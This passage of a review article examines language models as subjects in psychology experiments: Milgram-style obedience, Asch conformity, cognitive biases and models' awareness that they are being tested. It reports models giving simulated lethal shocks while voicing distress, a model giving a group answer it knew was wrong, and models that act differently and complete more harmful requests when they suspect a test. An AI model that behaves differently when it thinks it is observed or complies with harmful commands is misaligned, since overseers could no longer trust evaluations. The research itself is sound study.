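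The pattern of button presses also began differently in the driving scenario. Its opening text contains no practice round in which the subject presses the button, so the model had to produce the first press. In the record of a Mr. Tran, the model then keeps repeating its own sentence about pressing the button. Continuing a pattern can explain why he keeps pressing but not why he started, and the written instructions to the speaker are the obvious candidate for that. His record ends when he "breaks character" and calls the submersion cruel. The phrase "breaks character" fits an actor better than a deceived volunteer who believes the driver is really suffocating, though it comes from only one sentence in one run.

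### Eleven models as the teacher

More recent models are better suited to being participants because post-training has turned them into assistants that answer as themselves. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They switched off the hosting service's content filter.

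The model plays Alice, who has to shock Bob when he misremembers a pair of words, using a set of 12 buttons. Bob and the experimenter follow simple rules and speak only in prepared lines. Bob finds the first two shocks barely perceptible, flinches at the next two, says "Ouch" at the fifth and sixth, and calls the seventh and eighth very painful. After the ninth and tenth, he says he can't take it anymore and asks for the experiment to stop. He doesn't respond to the 11th shock or to the next words, and the experimenter counts his silence as a wrong answer. At each button, the model must begin its reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" and may then add a comment.

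When the model refuses, the experimenter responds with the next of five increasingly forceful prods. He never returns to the first prod, so the model's sixth refusal ends the run. Milgram's experimenter did return to the first prod, which meant that a participant could object at every switch and still count as fully obedient. It is therefore harder for a reluctant model to reach the end than it was for a reluctant participant in Milgram's experiment.

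Pihlakas and Dagohoy varied three things, giving eight conditions. They either kept the model's comments in the transcript or deleted them, leaving only the words "PRESSED" and "REFUSE" from its earlier turns. The fifth prod was either Milgram's "You have no other choice" or a threat to shut the model down. In half of the conditions, the program entered "PRESSED" at every odd-numbered button, as if the model had written it. They ran each model 30 times in each condition, for a total of 2,640 runs.

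The models gave the final shock in 800 runs, or 30%. The table shows how many times each model did so in 60 runs, 30 with the shutdown threat and 30 without it.

| Model | Comments kept | Comments kept, forced presses | Comments deleted | Comments deleted, forced presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B | 54 | 59 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma 3n | 29 | 54 | 59 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 48 | 44 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 8 | 34 | 32 |
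| gpt-oss-120b | 5 | 23 | 14 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 660 | 126 | 204 | 215 | 255 |

Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the final shock. Ten of the 11 reached it at least once, but four of those ten did so in fewer than 5% of their runs. In the condition closest to Milgram's, which has no threat, forced presses or deleted comments, the models gave the final shock in 65 of 330 runs (20%). Three models account for 63 of those runs: LFM2 with 28 of its 30, gpt-oss-20b with 20 and Gemma with 15. The other eight gave it in two of 240 runs.

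The shutdown threat made almost no difference, with 406 final shocks in the conditions that included it and 394 in the others. This is a weak test because a model saw the threat only after refusing five times, which the most obedient models rarely did. The threat also mixes two roles, since the experimenter is speaking to Alice, who is presumably a person, and a person can't be shut down. MiniMax tended to stop earlier in some conditions that included the threat, and Pihlakas and Dagohoy wonder whether the threat made it rebel. But the threat comes only with the last prod, so it can't explain why a model was already refusing.

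The spread between models is hard to reconcile with recall as a general explanation. The training data of all 11 models presumably covered Milgram's experiment, so if they were reproducing his result, they should often go to the end. Most hardly ever do. The spread is also hard to reconcile with simulation. If the models were simulating the same kind of volunteer, their obedience rates should be close to each other and to the human rate, but they are as far apart as 0% and 93%. Blaming the differences on poor simulation would make the account impossible to refute. Disposition fits better, because the models received the same script but differ in their training. They also differ in size, but size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since gpt-oss-120b obeyed far less than gpt-oss-20b, while Llama, one of the smallest models, almost never obeyed.

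The information account gets little support, because Bob's reactions are better evidence about his condition than the experimenter's remarks about protocol, which include no argument that Bob is safe. The instruction account could explain every press as simple compliance with a request, since the experimenter tells the model to press a numbered button. The design has no condition that would distinguish this explanation from others.

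### Distress and second thoughts

Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that models expressed distress while they kept administering shocks, as Milgram's subjects did. They observed this in the transcripts but haven't counted how often it happened. A count would do little to show whether the models were simulating human subjects, because a sentence such as "I'm uncomfortable with this" could equally come from a simulated volunteer or from an assistant that post-training has taught to voice concern about harm and to follow instructions.

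The study did measure when models first refused and how long they continued afterwards. In the condition closest to Milgram's, LFM2 first refused at about the ninth button on average, but the experimenter nearly always persuaded it to continue. In at least one run, gpt-oss-20b refused at the first button and still gave the final shock. Kimi first refused at about the sixth button on average and almost never pressed another after that. In this respect, LFM2 resembles Milgram's obedient subjects, who protested but kept giving shocks, much more than Kimi does.

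The format makes a faithful simulation impossible in one respect, because a model that can only press or refuse cannot give the shocks while breaking the rules of the memory test. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite a new analysis of Milgram's sessions by Kaposi and Sumeghy, who found that participants who gave every shock broke those rules in nearly half of the shock sequences. Some read out the next question while the learner was still protesting. Mr. Lopez, whose sentences were identical up to 300 volts, also behaved more regularly than these participants.

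### Refusals that the software threw away

Some of the final shocks came from a flaw in the procedure. If a reply contained neither a clear press nor a clear refusal, the program deleted it from the transcript and asked the model again, up to ten times. Most models followed the format, but the program couldn't read between 32% and 62% of the replies from the two gpt-oss models, depending on the model and the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy believe that most of these were refusals in the wrong format, though they haven't checked this systematically.

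Retrying unreadable replies can greatly increase how often a model presses the button. Suppose a model presses it in 20% of its replies and refuses in the wrong format in the other 80%. The program ignores each refusal and tries again, up to ten replies in total. The chance that all ten are unreadable is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the model ends up pressing the button 89% of the time without a prod from the experimenter. The deleted refusals never enter the transcript, so the model can't see them when it reaches the next button.

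The rule for classifying replies was also biased toward counting presses. If a reply opened with neither "PRESSED" nor a recognized refusal, the program searched the rest for the word "pressed" before it searched for "refuse". A reply such as "I'm sorry, I have already pressed too many of these" would therefore have counted as another press. It is unknown how often this happened.

The scoring also erred in the other direction, because ten unreadable replies in a row ended the run and counted as a refusal. This happened in 42 of the 240 runs with gpt-oss-120b and 23 of those with gpt-oss-20b.

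The flaw matters most for gpt-oss-20b, the only one of the 11 models that comes close to Milgram's figure. In the condition nearest to his, it gave the final shock in 20 of 30 runs, or 67%, compared with 65% for the men in Milgram's experiment. But about 40% of its replies in that condition were unreadable, so the match may largely reflect how many refusals the program failed to read rather than how well the model simulates them.

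### Does compliance carry itself forward?

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that the models obeyed partly because they were continuing a pattern of tokens, a process that operates at a lower level than any understanding of the situation. The idea comes from an earlier study by Pihlakas and Kuriakose, in which models balanced several goals competently at the start of a long task but later drifted into maximizing only one. It is also consistent with a finding they cite from Anil and colleagues, that models comply with harmful requests more often when the prompt contains more examples of compliance.

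The best evidence for the continuation account comes from deleting the models' comments. Models gave the final shock in 36% of runs when they saw only their previous actions, and in 25% when they could also read their comments. DeepSeek-V3 gave it in 66 of 120 runs without the comments and 8 of 120 with them. The script and the number of decisions were the same in both conditions. The continuation account predicts this difference because a column of identical words is a stronger pattern than one with varied remarks in between.

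But deleting the remarks also removes their content. If Alice has said at button seven that she's worried about Bob, the transcript contains a reason to stop and evidence that she might. Without the remark, it shows only that she has pressed seven buttons in silence, so a model that simulates her should predict that she'll press the eighth. The result therefore shows that the transcript influences later decisions, but not whether the model is merely continuing a pattern or inferring Alice's character.

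Forced presses raised the share of final shocks from 26% to 35%, but this may not be evidence of momentum, because they also halved the number of decisions from 12 to six, leaving fewer chances to refuse. With its comments kept, gpt-oss-20b reached the end in 60% of runs without forced presses and in 80% with them. If it had the same chance of getting through each decision, halving their number would already have raised 60% to 77%, the square root of 0.6, leaving only about three percentage points for momentum to explain. For Gemma, the same calculation raises 48% to 70%, but the actual figure was 90%, so something besides the smaller number of decisions may have contributed. Assuming an equal chance at each decision is rough, since refusals become more likely as Bob's condition worsens.

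The timing of the first refusal suggests a modest effect. On average, the first refusal came at button 6.6 without forced presses and at 8.2 with them. These averages cover ten models and exclude Gemma, which hardly ever refused in some conditions. Up to one button of the delay is automatic, because a model that would have refused at button seven can't do so until button eight. The remaining 0.6 is what one would expect if a record of compliance makes a model slower to object, but Pihlakas and Dagohoy did no significance tests.

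Their tables also contain evidence against a purely mechanical pattern. In one condition, with comments deleted and no forced presses, Qwen2.5-7B never refused before the tenth button in 30 runs, and its first refusal came at 10.08 on average. By then its only moves had been nine identical presses, which is as strong a pattern as the experiment can produce. Then Bob said for the first time that he couldn't take it anymore, and the model refused at once in nearly every run. Only five runs reached the final shock. A model insensitive to the meaning of the situation couldn't have done this. The simulated subjects who stopped at the first pounding on the wall are weaker evidence for the same point.

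So repeated compliance may make a model less ready to refuse, but a plea from the victim can override this effect, more easily in some models than in others. Even where the effect holds, it would not distinguish models from people. Sunk cost and the need to justify past actions are standard explanations of why Milgram's men kept going, and a good simulation of those men would have to show the same tendency to continue.

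Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose, but haven't run, a control that hides the model's past actions to see whether it becomes less obedient. This would show whether the history matters. To find out why it matters, one could keep every press of the shock button in the history but word each one differently. That would weaken the repeated pattern of tokens without changing how committed a person would be after giving the same shocks.

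### Ben-Zion's digital Milgram

The models in that experiment were open-weight, several were small, and none had a content filter. Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, describes a version that included well-known commercial models in a CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team gave the teacher's role to several AI agents (models set up to take actions as well as answer questions), including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-weight model Kimi. The team told each agent that a real student was sitting in the next room and didn't mention that this was a simulation. In 79% of the 80 runs, the agent went all the way to 450 volts.

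That figure is close to the 75% of Aher's simulated subjects and above Milgram's 65%, although the difference from the human rate is again well within the range of chance. Ben-Zion doesn't break it down by model in the interview. The results with 11 models make that breakdown important, because 79% could be the average of some agents that always obey and others that mostly refuse. Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in 240 runs for Pihlakas and Dagohoy. But if Ben-Zion divided his 80 runs equally among the four models he names, the other three would make up only 75% of the total, so his Kimi must have obeyed at least occasionally. A different version of the model or a different prompt could explain the discrepancy.

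When an agent refused on the grounds that it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human. Ben-Zion stresses that they didn't tell it how to behave. Even so, they were dismissing the agent's reason for refusing, which makes the request a kind of prod. If agents then obeyed, they may have switched from the Assistant to a simulated human who obeys, as the simulation account holds, or they may have understood that the researchers wanted the experiment to continue, as the instruction account holds. Comparing them with agents that received a neutral "please continue" at the same point could distinguish the two. At the least, the 79% combines agents that obeyed as themselves with agents that obeyed after being asked to imagine being human.

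Afterwards the team asked the agents to judge the morality of what they had done. The agents rated 450 volts as worse than 300, and 300 as worse than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood they were doing wrong and did it anyway. The ratings show that the agents could rank the shocks when asked, but not that this judgment influenced what they did while pressing the switches, or that they believed there was a student next door. Not telling the agents about the simulation doesn't guarantee that they believed the setup was real. Whether Milgram's own participants believed it is disputed, and a model has probably read about many more fake shock generators than real ones.

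## Whether the model has to be told which experiment it is in

An agent that recognizes Milgram's laboratory might obey because it remembers that most of his subjects did. It might also take the setup as a hint of what the researchers want, or conclude that nobody is getting hurt. Psychologists hide an experiment's purpose from their subjects for similar reasons. With a language model, researchers can vary this knowledge by including or omitting the experiment's name in the prompt.

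### Recognition, recall and requests

To recognize an experiment, a model has to identify it from the situation in the prompt, as a psychology student might on seeing three lines and a row of people who all give the same wrong answer. Recalling the result is a further step, and *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes a test of recall alone. The researchers gave a language model a published paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked what effect size to expect. They flagged the paper as possibly memorized if the answer was within 0.05 of the published value on Cohen's *d*, a scale that expresses effects in standard deviations, though a lucky guess would also be flagged.

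A model can follow the name of an experiment as an instruction without taking either step. Someone who has never heard of Asch can work out from the words "conformity experiment" what the experimenter probably expects. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) draws a similar distinction for four personality and attitude questionnaires, testing separately whether 21 models can reproduce the questions, know how to score the answers, and can answer so as to reach a given score. The models showed substantial ability in all three. But a model that can produce a requested score doesn't necessarily aim for one when nobody asks it to.

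Recognition alone doesn't favor recall over instruction, and it doesn't exclude simulation, because real participants sometimes recognize an experiment as well.

### The design of PsyAgentBench

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) built a set of experiments called PsyAgentBench to separate these possibilities. Each experiment has a named and a blind condition. In the named condition, the system prompt states, for example, that the model is a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the blind condition, the system prompt presents the same task as a routine group exercise, without psychological vocabulary.

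Each experiment also has a canonical version, the textbook task, and a novel version with the same structure but invented content. Bose calls the novel version "counterfactual". In the novel version of Asch's experiment, the model matches strings of symbols instead of lines. Five scripted confederates write their answers into a shared transcript before the model gives its own, and on the critical trials they all give the same wrong answer.

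Bose combined these four versions with three persona settings (no persona, an agreeable one and a disagreeable one), for 12 conditions per experiment. Bose ran each condition with 20 random seeds and eight to 12 items per seed, at a temperature of 0.7.

An effect that appears only when the experiment is named depends on the name, and one that appears only in the canonical version depends on the familiar content. A model with a general human tendency to conform should show the effect in all four versions.

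### Asch's experiment with and without its name

Bose ran the Asch experiment on three open-weight models. The table shows how often the models gave the group's wrong answer when they had no persona. Each condition had 120 answers.

| Model | Blind, canonical | Blind, novel | Named, canonical | Named, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
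| gpt-oss-120B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |

In the blind condition, all three models almost always gave the right answer. Even allowing for chance, yielding zero times in 120 puts the true rate below about 3%. This condition most resembles that of Asch's subjects, who thought they were judging lines and didn't know about the confederates. They yielded on 36.8% of critical trials, and subjects in later experiments with his lines yielded on an average of 25%. A model that simulated such people by default should have yielded far more often than these did.

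If a routine task shared with other agents gives the model no human participant to simulate, as one could object, the simulation account survives only by depending on prompts that call for a human character. Blind prompts may also lead the model to make unintended assumptions. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) demonstrates this with simulated shoppers and 40 products. When the researchers changed a product's price in a blind prompt, they also changed features of the imagined situation that the prompt had left open, and the resulting demand curves were implausible. Similarly, a model might suspect a trick or a malfunction if five agents all misjudged an easy line, whereas Asch's subjects had seen their fellow students judge lines correctly in the first rounds.

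Despite the zeros, models sometimes yield when the prompt doesn't name an experiment. Soffer and colleagues found average conformity of 13.3% across nine sets of questions, many of them harder than comparing lines. In Aher's narrated experiment, 75 of 100 simulated subjects gave every shock although the text never mentioned Milgram.

Naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from zero to 83.3%, though one would expect a simulated person who knows that the others are confederates to conform less. Experiments on people don't suggest a large increase either. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) recounts that Mummolo and Peterson told some of their more than 12,000 participants the hypothesis of the study they were in, and this did not change the effects. Their experiments didn't involve a group of confederates, so the comparison is loose, but a rise of 83 points is hard to attribute to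 how people respond to learning an experiment's purpose.

The simulation account has another possible defense. The name might switch the model from the Assistant to a typical participant in Asch's original experiment, who doesn't know the trick. In the mixture formula, if the participant yields 37% of the time, the Assistant never yields, and the participant's probability is *w*, the model conforms at a rate of

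*w* × 0.37 + (1 − *w*) × 0 = 0.37*w*

This rate can't exceed 37%, however probable the participant becomes. Explaining the 83.3% by simulation therefore requires a character who conforms more than twice as often as Asch's subjects did. A model could easily reach 83.3% if it had learned "people conform in Asch's experiment" or treated the experiment's name as a request to conform.

The model's 39.2% conformity rate in the novel version is within three points of Asch's 36.8%, but the match is misleading. Nobody has measured how often people yield on Bose's symbols, and the same model conforms at 83.3% on the task that Asch's subjects did. A study that had run only the novel version might have reported that the model conforms like a human.

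The model's explanations suggest that it didn't misjudge the lines. In answers that conformed, it identified the correct line and then gave the group's answer instead, writing in one case that it was following the group's consensus even though the correct line was 15 units long. This counts against the information account, in which the group changes the model's view of which answer is right. Some of Asch's subjects also knew the right answer and gave the wrong one, so the remark could come from a simulated subject as easily as from a model following a request. Bose warns that the explanations are generated text and don't reveal the mechanism.

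Naming the experiment had no such effect on the two Llama models, although their pre-training data almost certainly included descriptions of Asch's work. Such training and the experiment's name are therefore not enough, even together, to make a model conform. gpt-oss-120B may have responded differently because it writes out its reasoning before answering, and so can work out what the name implies, but the models also differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

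### Symbols instead of lines

If a model's conformity comes from its memory of a particular task, it should fall when the content becomes unfamiliar. Bose measured this with the share of conformity that remained in the novel version. The main comparison uses the named condition with an agreeable persona, a sentence that describes the model as warm and cooperative and as valuing group harmony highly. With this persona, Llama 3.3 70B also conformed:

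- Llama 3.3 70B fell from 46.2% to 3.8%, keeping 3.8 / 46.2, or 8%, of the effect.
- gpt-oss-120B fell from 96.7% to 85.8%, keeping 89%.
- Llama 3.1 8B fell from 10.0% to 2.2%, keeping 22%.

The result for Llama 3.3 70B is the clearest evidence for recall in Bose's study. The name and the persona sentence are the same in both versions, so if the model were only following them as instructions, it should have conformed about equally. If the Llama models were using the group's answers as information, they should have conformed more on the symbol tasks, because they made errors on up to 10% of them when answering alone, but they conformed less. These errors also make the comparison less exact, because Bose only partly corrects for them.

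The memory involved must be fairly narrow, since Llama seems to have associated conforming with the line task itself. Llama was told in both versions that it was in an Asch replication, so it didn't have to recognize the experiment from the lines. If it had simply applied the knowledge that participants in Asch's experiment conform, it could have conformed with symbols too.

For gpt-oss-120B, the 89% understates how much the content mattered. With the agreeable persona, the model's conformity on lines was already close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. The odds of conforming still fell from 29 to 1 (116 conforming answers against four) to about 6 to 1 (103 against 17). Without the persona, the model kept only 47% of its effect, and the odds fell from 5 to 1 to about 0.64 to 1. So familiar content made a considerable difference to this model too. The persona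 sentence may have hidden much of that difference because it was close to an instruction to agree with the group.

The effect that remains after the content changes could still come from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes two types of memory in its tests of models on knowledge questions. Paraphrasing a question keeps a model from relying on memory of its exact wording, but detecting knowledge stored in a more distributed form requires new material. Bose's symbols replace the wording and the objects but keep the unanimous group and the obvious right answer. A model that had learned how conformity experiments generally go could apply that knowledge to symbols as readily as to lines.

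A model's failure to recognize a paper's text is weak evidence that it doesn't know the result, because it can know what Asch found, for example, from textbooks and retellings without having seen his papers. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) replicated 133 published findings while keeping the simulated participants unaware of each study's goals. To test whether the model recognized the original papers, the researchers asked it to pick out verbatim passages from them in multiple-choice questions, on the assumption that it would do so more often for papers it had seen in training.

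### Three biases in gpt-oss-120B

Bose tested the remaining effects only on gpt-oss-120B. The table shows the model's results without a persona, next to the human figures Bose compares them with. All figures are on a scale where 0 means no effect, and conformity rates are given as proportions.

| Effect | Blind, canonical | Blind, novel | Named, canonical | Named, novel | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
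| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.833 | 0.392 | about 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.787 | about 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.000 | 1.010 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | about 0.35 |

The standard test of framing comes from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the gain version, one program saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the same programs by how many people die, so 400 people die under the certain program. The framing effect is the share of participants who choose the certain program in the gain version minus the share who choose it in the loss version. Tversky and Kahneman found shares of 72% and 22%, an effect of 0.50.

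In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B almost always chose the certain option in both the gain and loss versions. When the prompt named the experiment, it chose that option in 99.4% of gain trials but only 37.5% of loss trials. The difference, 0.619, is not far from the human effect of 0.50, although the model chose the certain option much more often than people did in both versions.

The effect grew to 0.787 in an invented scenario about a logistics failure. A model reproducing the published figures should have come closest to them, and shown the stronger effect, on the disease problem. Bose concludes that memory of the specific result can't explain this pattern. The model may instead have learned that framing experiments show a difference between gains and losses, and applied this more freely where it had no published figures to recall. The instruction account also fits. Simulation fits poorly,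 because the model, unlike ordinary people, didn't show the effect without being told that it was in a framing experiment.

Each version used only one scenario, however, so a feature of the logistics story could have caused the increase. In the named condition, a disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

**Anchoring.** The anchoring index compares the change in people's estimates with the difference between the anchors they saw. Suppose people who first see 500 miles estimate a river's length at 1,500 miles, and people who first see 5,000 estimate it at 3,700. The index is

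(3,700 − 1,500) / (5,000 − 500) ≈ 0.49

which is about the human figure in the table. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved by the full difference.

On questions of general knowledge, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it had learned, and its median index was exactly zero in every condition. When Bose asked about invented quantities, the model answered with a number very close to the anchor. The name made little difference. This pattern favors the information account. For an invented commodity, the anchor is the only number in the prompt, so using it is a reasonable way to estimate and may not be a bias.

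People often have a rough idea of a river's length and let an anchor pull their estimate partway. The model showed no such partial pull, though Bose didn't include questions it had partial knowledge of. Combining the two kinds of questions would hide this difference. With equal numbers of each, the average index without a name would be about (0 + 0.951) / 2, or 0.48, which would match the human value almost exactly even though neither kind of question produced a human-like response.

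In the sunk cost experiment, the model decided whether to continue a business project, with or without a statement about money already spent on it. Mentioning past spending made no difference in any of the four versions. Across all 12 conditions, including those with personas, the largest difference was about two percentage points, compared with about 35 in people.

A model that simulated ordinary decision-makers should have shown the sunk cost effect. The result also counts against instruction and recall as general explanations, since naming the experiment made no difference even though the model has almost certainly read about sunk costs. But the name might have worked as a warning, because popular writing usually presents sunk cost as a fallacy to avoid.

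Bose's stories also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. If this information made the model reject every project, past spending could not have affected its choices. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro that also found weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models, so the absence may not be specific to these stories. For gpt-oss-120B, Bose's result does not support explaining obedience in Milgram's experiment by sunk cost.

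No single explanation covers all four effects. Naming the experiment brings out conformity and framing effects, which suggests that the model is following an instruction or recalling a general plot. Anchoring depends on what the model knows, and its sunk-cost answers look more like an assistant's ordinary business advice. Bose therefore argues against giving a model a single score for its susceptibility to bias. How far this extends to other models is unclear, since four of the five completed experiments used only gpt-oss-120B. In one of those four, on favoring one's own group, frequent refusals also complicated the results.

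### Giving the experiment a wrong name

Bose's named condition tells the model that it is in a psychology experiment, gives it the role of a participant, and includes a researcher's name and the word "conformity". Any of these changes could have caused the rise from zero to 83.3%.

Bose proposes separating them by giving the model an incorrect label, for example by telling it that Asch's task is a study of anchoring, but hasn't run this test. If gpt-oss-120B still conformed, mentioning a psychology experiment would be enough to change its behavior. If its conformity returned to zero, the particular name would matter. One could also attach the conformity label to an anchoring question whose answer the model knows. If the model took the label as an instruction, it might move towards the anchor, which it had ignored in every canonical condition.

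Testing the parts of the correct name separately would help distinguish recall from instruction. A wrong name wouldn't fully do this, because both depend on the name. A prompt that mentions "the Asch experiment" without the word "conformity" should work only on a model that knows what Asch studied. A prompt about "a study of conformity" by an invented psychologist could work through the ordinary meaning of "conformity". Comparing the two prompts would show how much of the effect requires knowledge of the original experiment.

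Bose also proposes testing whether structural cues can trigger conformity without a label. The blind canonical prompts already include the lines and the unanimous wrong majority, and they produced no conformity. A stronger test could add the classroom, the students who answer aloud in turn, and the cover story about visual judgment. If conformity then appeared, either recognition or simulation could explain it, so the test would also need an equally detailed scene that doesn't come from a famous experiment.

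The existing results come from one author using one hosting service and one temperature. The 120 answers in each Asch condition come from 20 seeds, so they aren't fully independent, and Bose's confidence intervals don't account for this. The difference between zero and 83.3% is too large for this to matter, but smaller differences are less certain. Using a single scenario for each version is a greater concern, because more seeds can't show whether another invented task would have given the same result.

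### Recognition without a name

Some models respond to cues without being told which test they are taking. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-question personality test in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. From five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

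When more questions were presented together, the models described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. GPT-4's scores shifted by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations when it was given 20 questions at a time instead of one. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey affected its answer to a single question about as much as presenting five questions together. The cues therefore had roughly the same effect as naming the survey, whereas they had no effect in Bose's Asch experiment.

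The personality survey differs from the other task in giving a model a chance to make itself look good. Post-training has probably rewarded the model for seeming agreeable and reliable, so this trained disposition may explain much of the shift. People also give flattering answers on such surveys, so simulation remains a possible explanation. Paraphrasing the questions barely reduced the effect, so the effect didn't depend on the model remembering their exact words. But Salecha and colleagues tested models released in 2024 or earlier, and they measured identification separately from the answers, so they didn't show that a model identified the survey while answering it.

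Models seem to recognize less famous studies only rarely. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models the instructions, questions and sample items from 175 published experiments and asked them to name the papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them, or 16.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Open-weight models averaged 0.11%. This is a strict test, because a model could know an experiment well without remembering the paper's title.

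Wu and colleagues also checked whether models reproduced human answers better on the experiments they recognized. They measured recognition by how similar the title a model recalled was to the correct one, and correlated this with the model's fit to human data. The correlation was about 0.1 for each of the three models they report, too small to distinguish from zero. Recognition therefore doesn't explain much of the fit in this collection. It may matter more for Asch and Milgram, whose results appear in so many books that a model could learn them without the original paper.

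A model may also notice that it is in a test without knowing which one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways of measuring it. A model shows unprompted awareness when it mentions a test in its reasoning or answer without being asked, and prompted awareness when it can tell tests from ordinary use after being asked. Wu tested recognition by asking the models, so even Gemini's 16.6% doesn't show that it would have thought of the papers unprompted.

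*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models, when asked, could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from those of ordinary use well above chance. But the result can depend strongly on the question. On the same transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 scored at most 0.05 on a question about motivation and above 0.89 on one about origin. A single question may therefore fail to show that a model recognizes an experiment, even when a different question would show it.

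Unprompted awareness is less frequent but not negligible. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) tested three open-weight reasoning models on pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair mentioned a plausible website or organization, and the other mentioned an obviously invented one, such as a site with "mock" in its address. Another language model checked their reasoning and found that they voiced a suspicion that the user was testing them in 12% to 23% of cases and recognized that the scenario wasn't real in 22% to 32%. These results don't show that the models connected the requests with a known experiment.

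Such a difference between models might help explain Bose's results. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) reports that reasoning models recognized an evaluation in 32.6% more cases than models without reasoning, and that very small models hardly changed their behavior in response. Only one of Bose's three models, gpt-oss-120B, is a reasoning model. But Bose told every model about the experiment in the named prompt, so being better at detecting tests can't by itself explain why only one of them began to conform.

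Awareness of a test also doesn't always push a model in the same direction. Abdelnabi and Salem found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied models' remarks about testing, then edited the models' parameters to strengthen or weaken it. In QwQ-32B, strengthening the pattern raised the share of realistic forgery requests the model carried out from 36% to 56%, and weakening it lowered the share to 29%. In Qwen3-32B, weakening the pattern raised compliance from 20% to 42%, while strengthening it had little effect. The edits may have changed more than test awareness, but because weakening the pattern had opposite effects in the two models, it is risky to assume that a model obeys more whenever it suspects an experiment.

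The effect of invented targets was more consistent in the unedited models. QwQ-32B carried out 70% of forgery requests involving a made-up university and 36% of those involving a real one, and the other two models also complied more often when the target was made up. If they treat Milgram's learner the same way, a prompt could raise obedience by making him seem fictional, without naming the experiment. Perry suspects that the men who doubted the shocks were real were similarly more willing to obey.

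## Conformity when other people's answers carry information

In Bose's named Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B identified the right line but gave the group's answer anyway. On the information account, however, a model follows a majority because the other answers are evidence, so it should yield mainly when it is unsure and the group's answer is plausible. It shouldn't matter who can see its reply.

### What five answers are worth

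Suppose a model finds two words equally suitable for a blank in a sentence, then reads that five people chose the second. Assume that each person picks the better word 60% of the time, independently of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of the second word rise from 1 to

(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6

and its probability rises from 50% to 88%. Choosing it is now the model's best guess.

The same five answers barely affect a model that was already confident. If it gave the second word a probability of 0.1%, they raise that probability to less than 1%.

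For the undecided model, the first few answers matter most. One person's answer raises the probability to 60%, two to 69%, five to 88% and ten to 98%. These figures assume that the people decided independently. If four of the five copied the first, their answers add no information, and the probability stays at 60%.

How often a model gives an answer can differ from how strongly it believes that answer, though. A model that always gives the word it considers more probable would change its answer in every run if its belief moved from 49% to 51%.

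### Plausible and implausible words

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences, each missing a word. One of the sentences is about hikers who climb to a summit because of stories about the view.

They first asked each model to fill each blank 100 times and noted the words it gave at least five times. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, then suggested words that the tested model had never given, at a near, medium or far distance in meaning from the tested model's most frequent word. Each multiple-choice question offered two words from this combined pool, plus two fillers of distant meaning. Each model answered a question 100 times alone and 100 times at each of four group sizes, after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten other participants.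 These participants all chose the word of the pair that the model had picked less often when alone.

The conformity shift is the change in that word's share of the answers:

Δₙ = ŝₙ − ŝ₀

Here ŝₙ is the share with *n* other participants and ŝ₀ is the share when the model answers alone. A model that picks the word 40% of the time alone and 70% of the time with the group has a shift of 30 percentage points.

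With ten other participants, the models shifted by an average of 49 points toward words they sometimes produced themselves. They shifted by 30 points toward words close in meaning that they had never produced, by 24 toward words of medium distance in meaning, and by zero toward distant words. For words they sometimes produced, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted by 33 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73, but no model shifted by more than two points in any type of pair that included a distant word.

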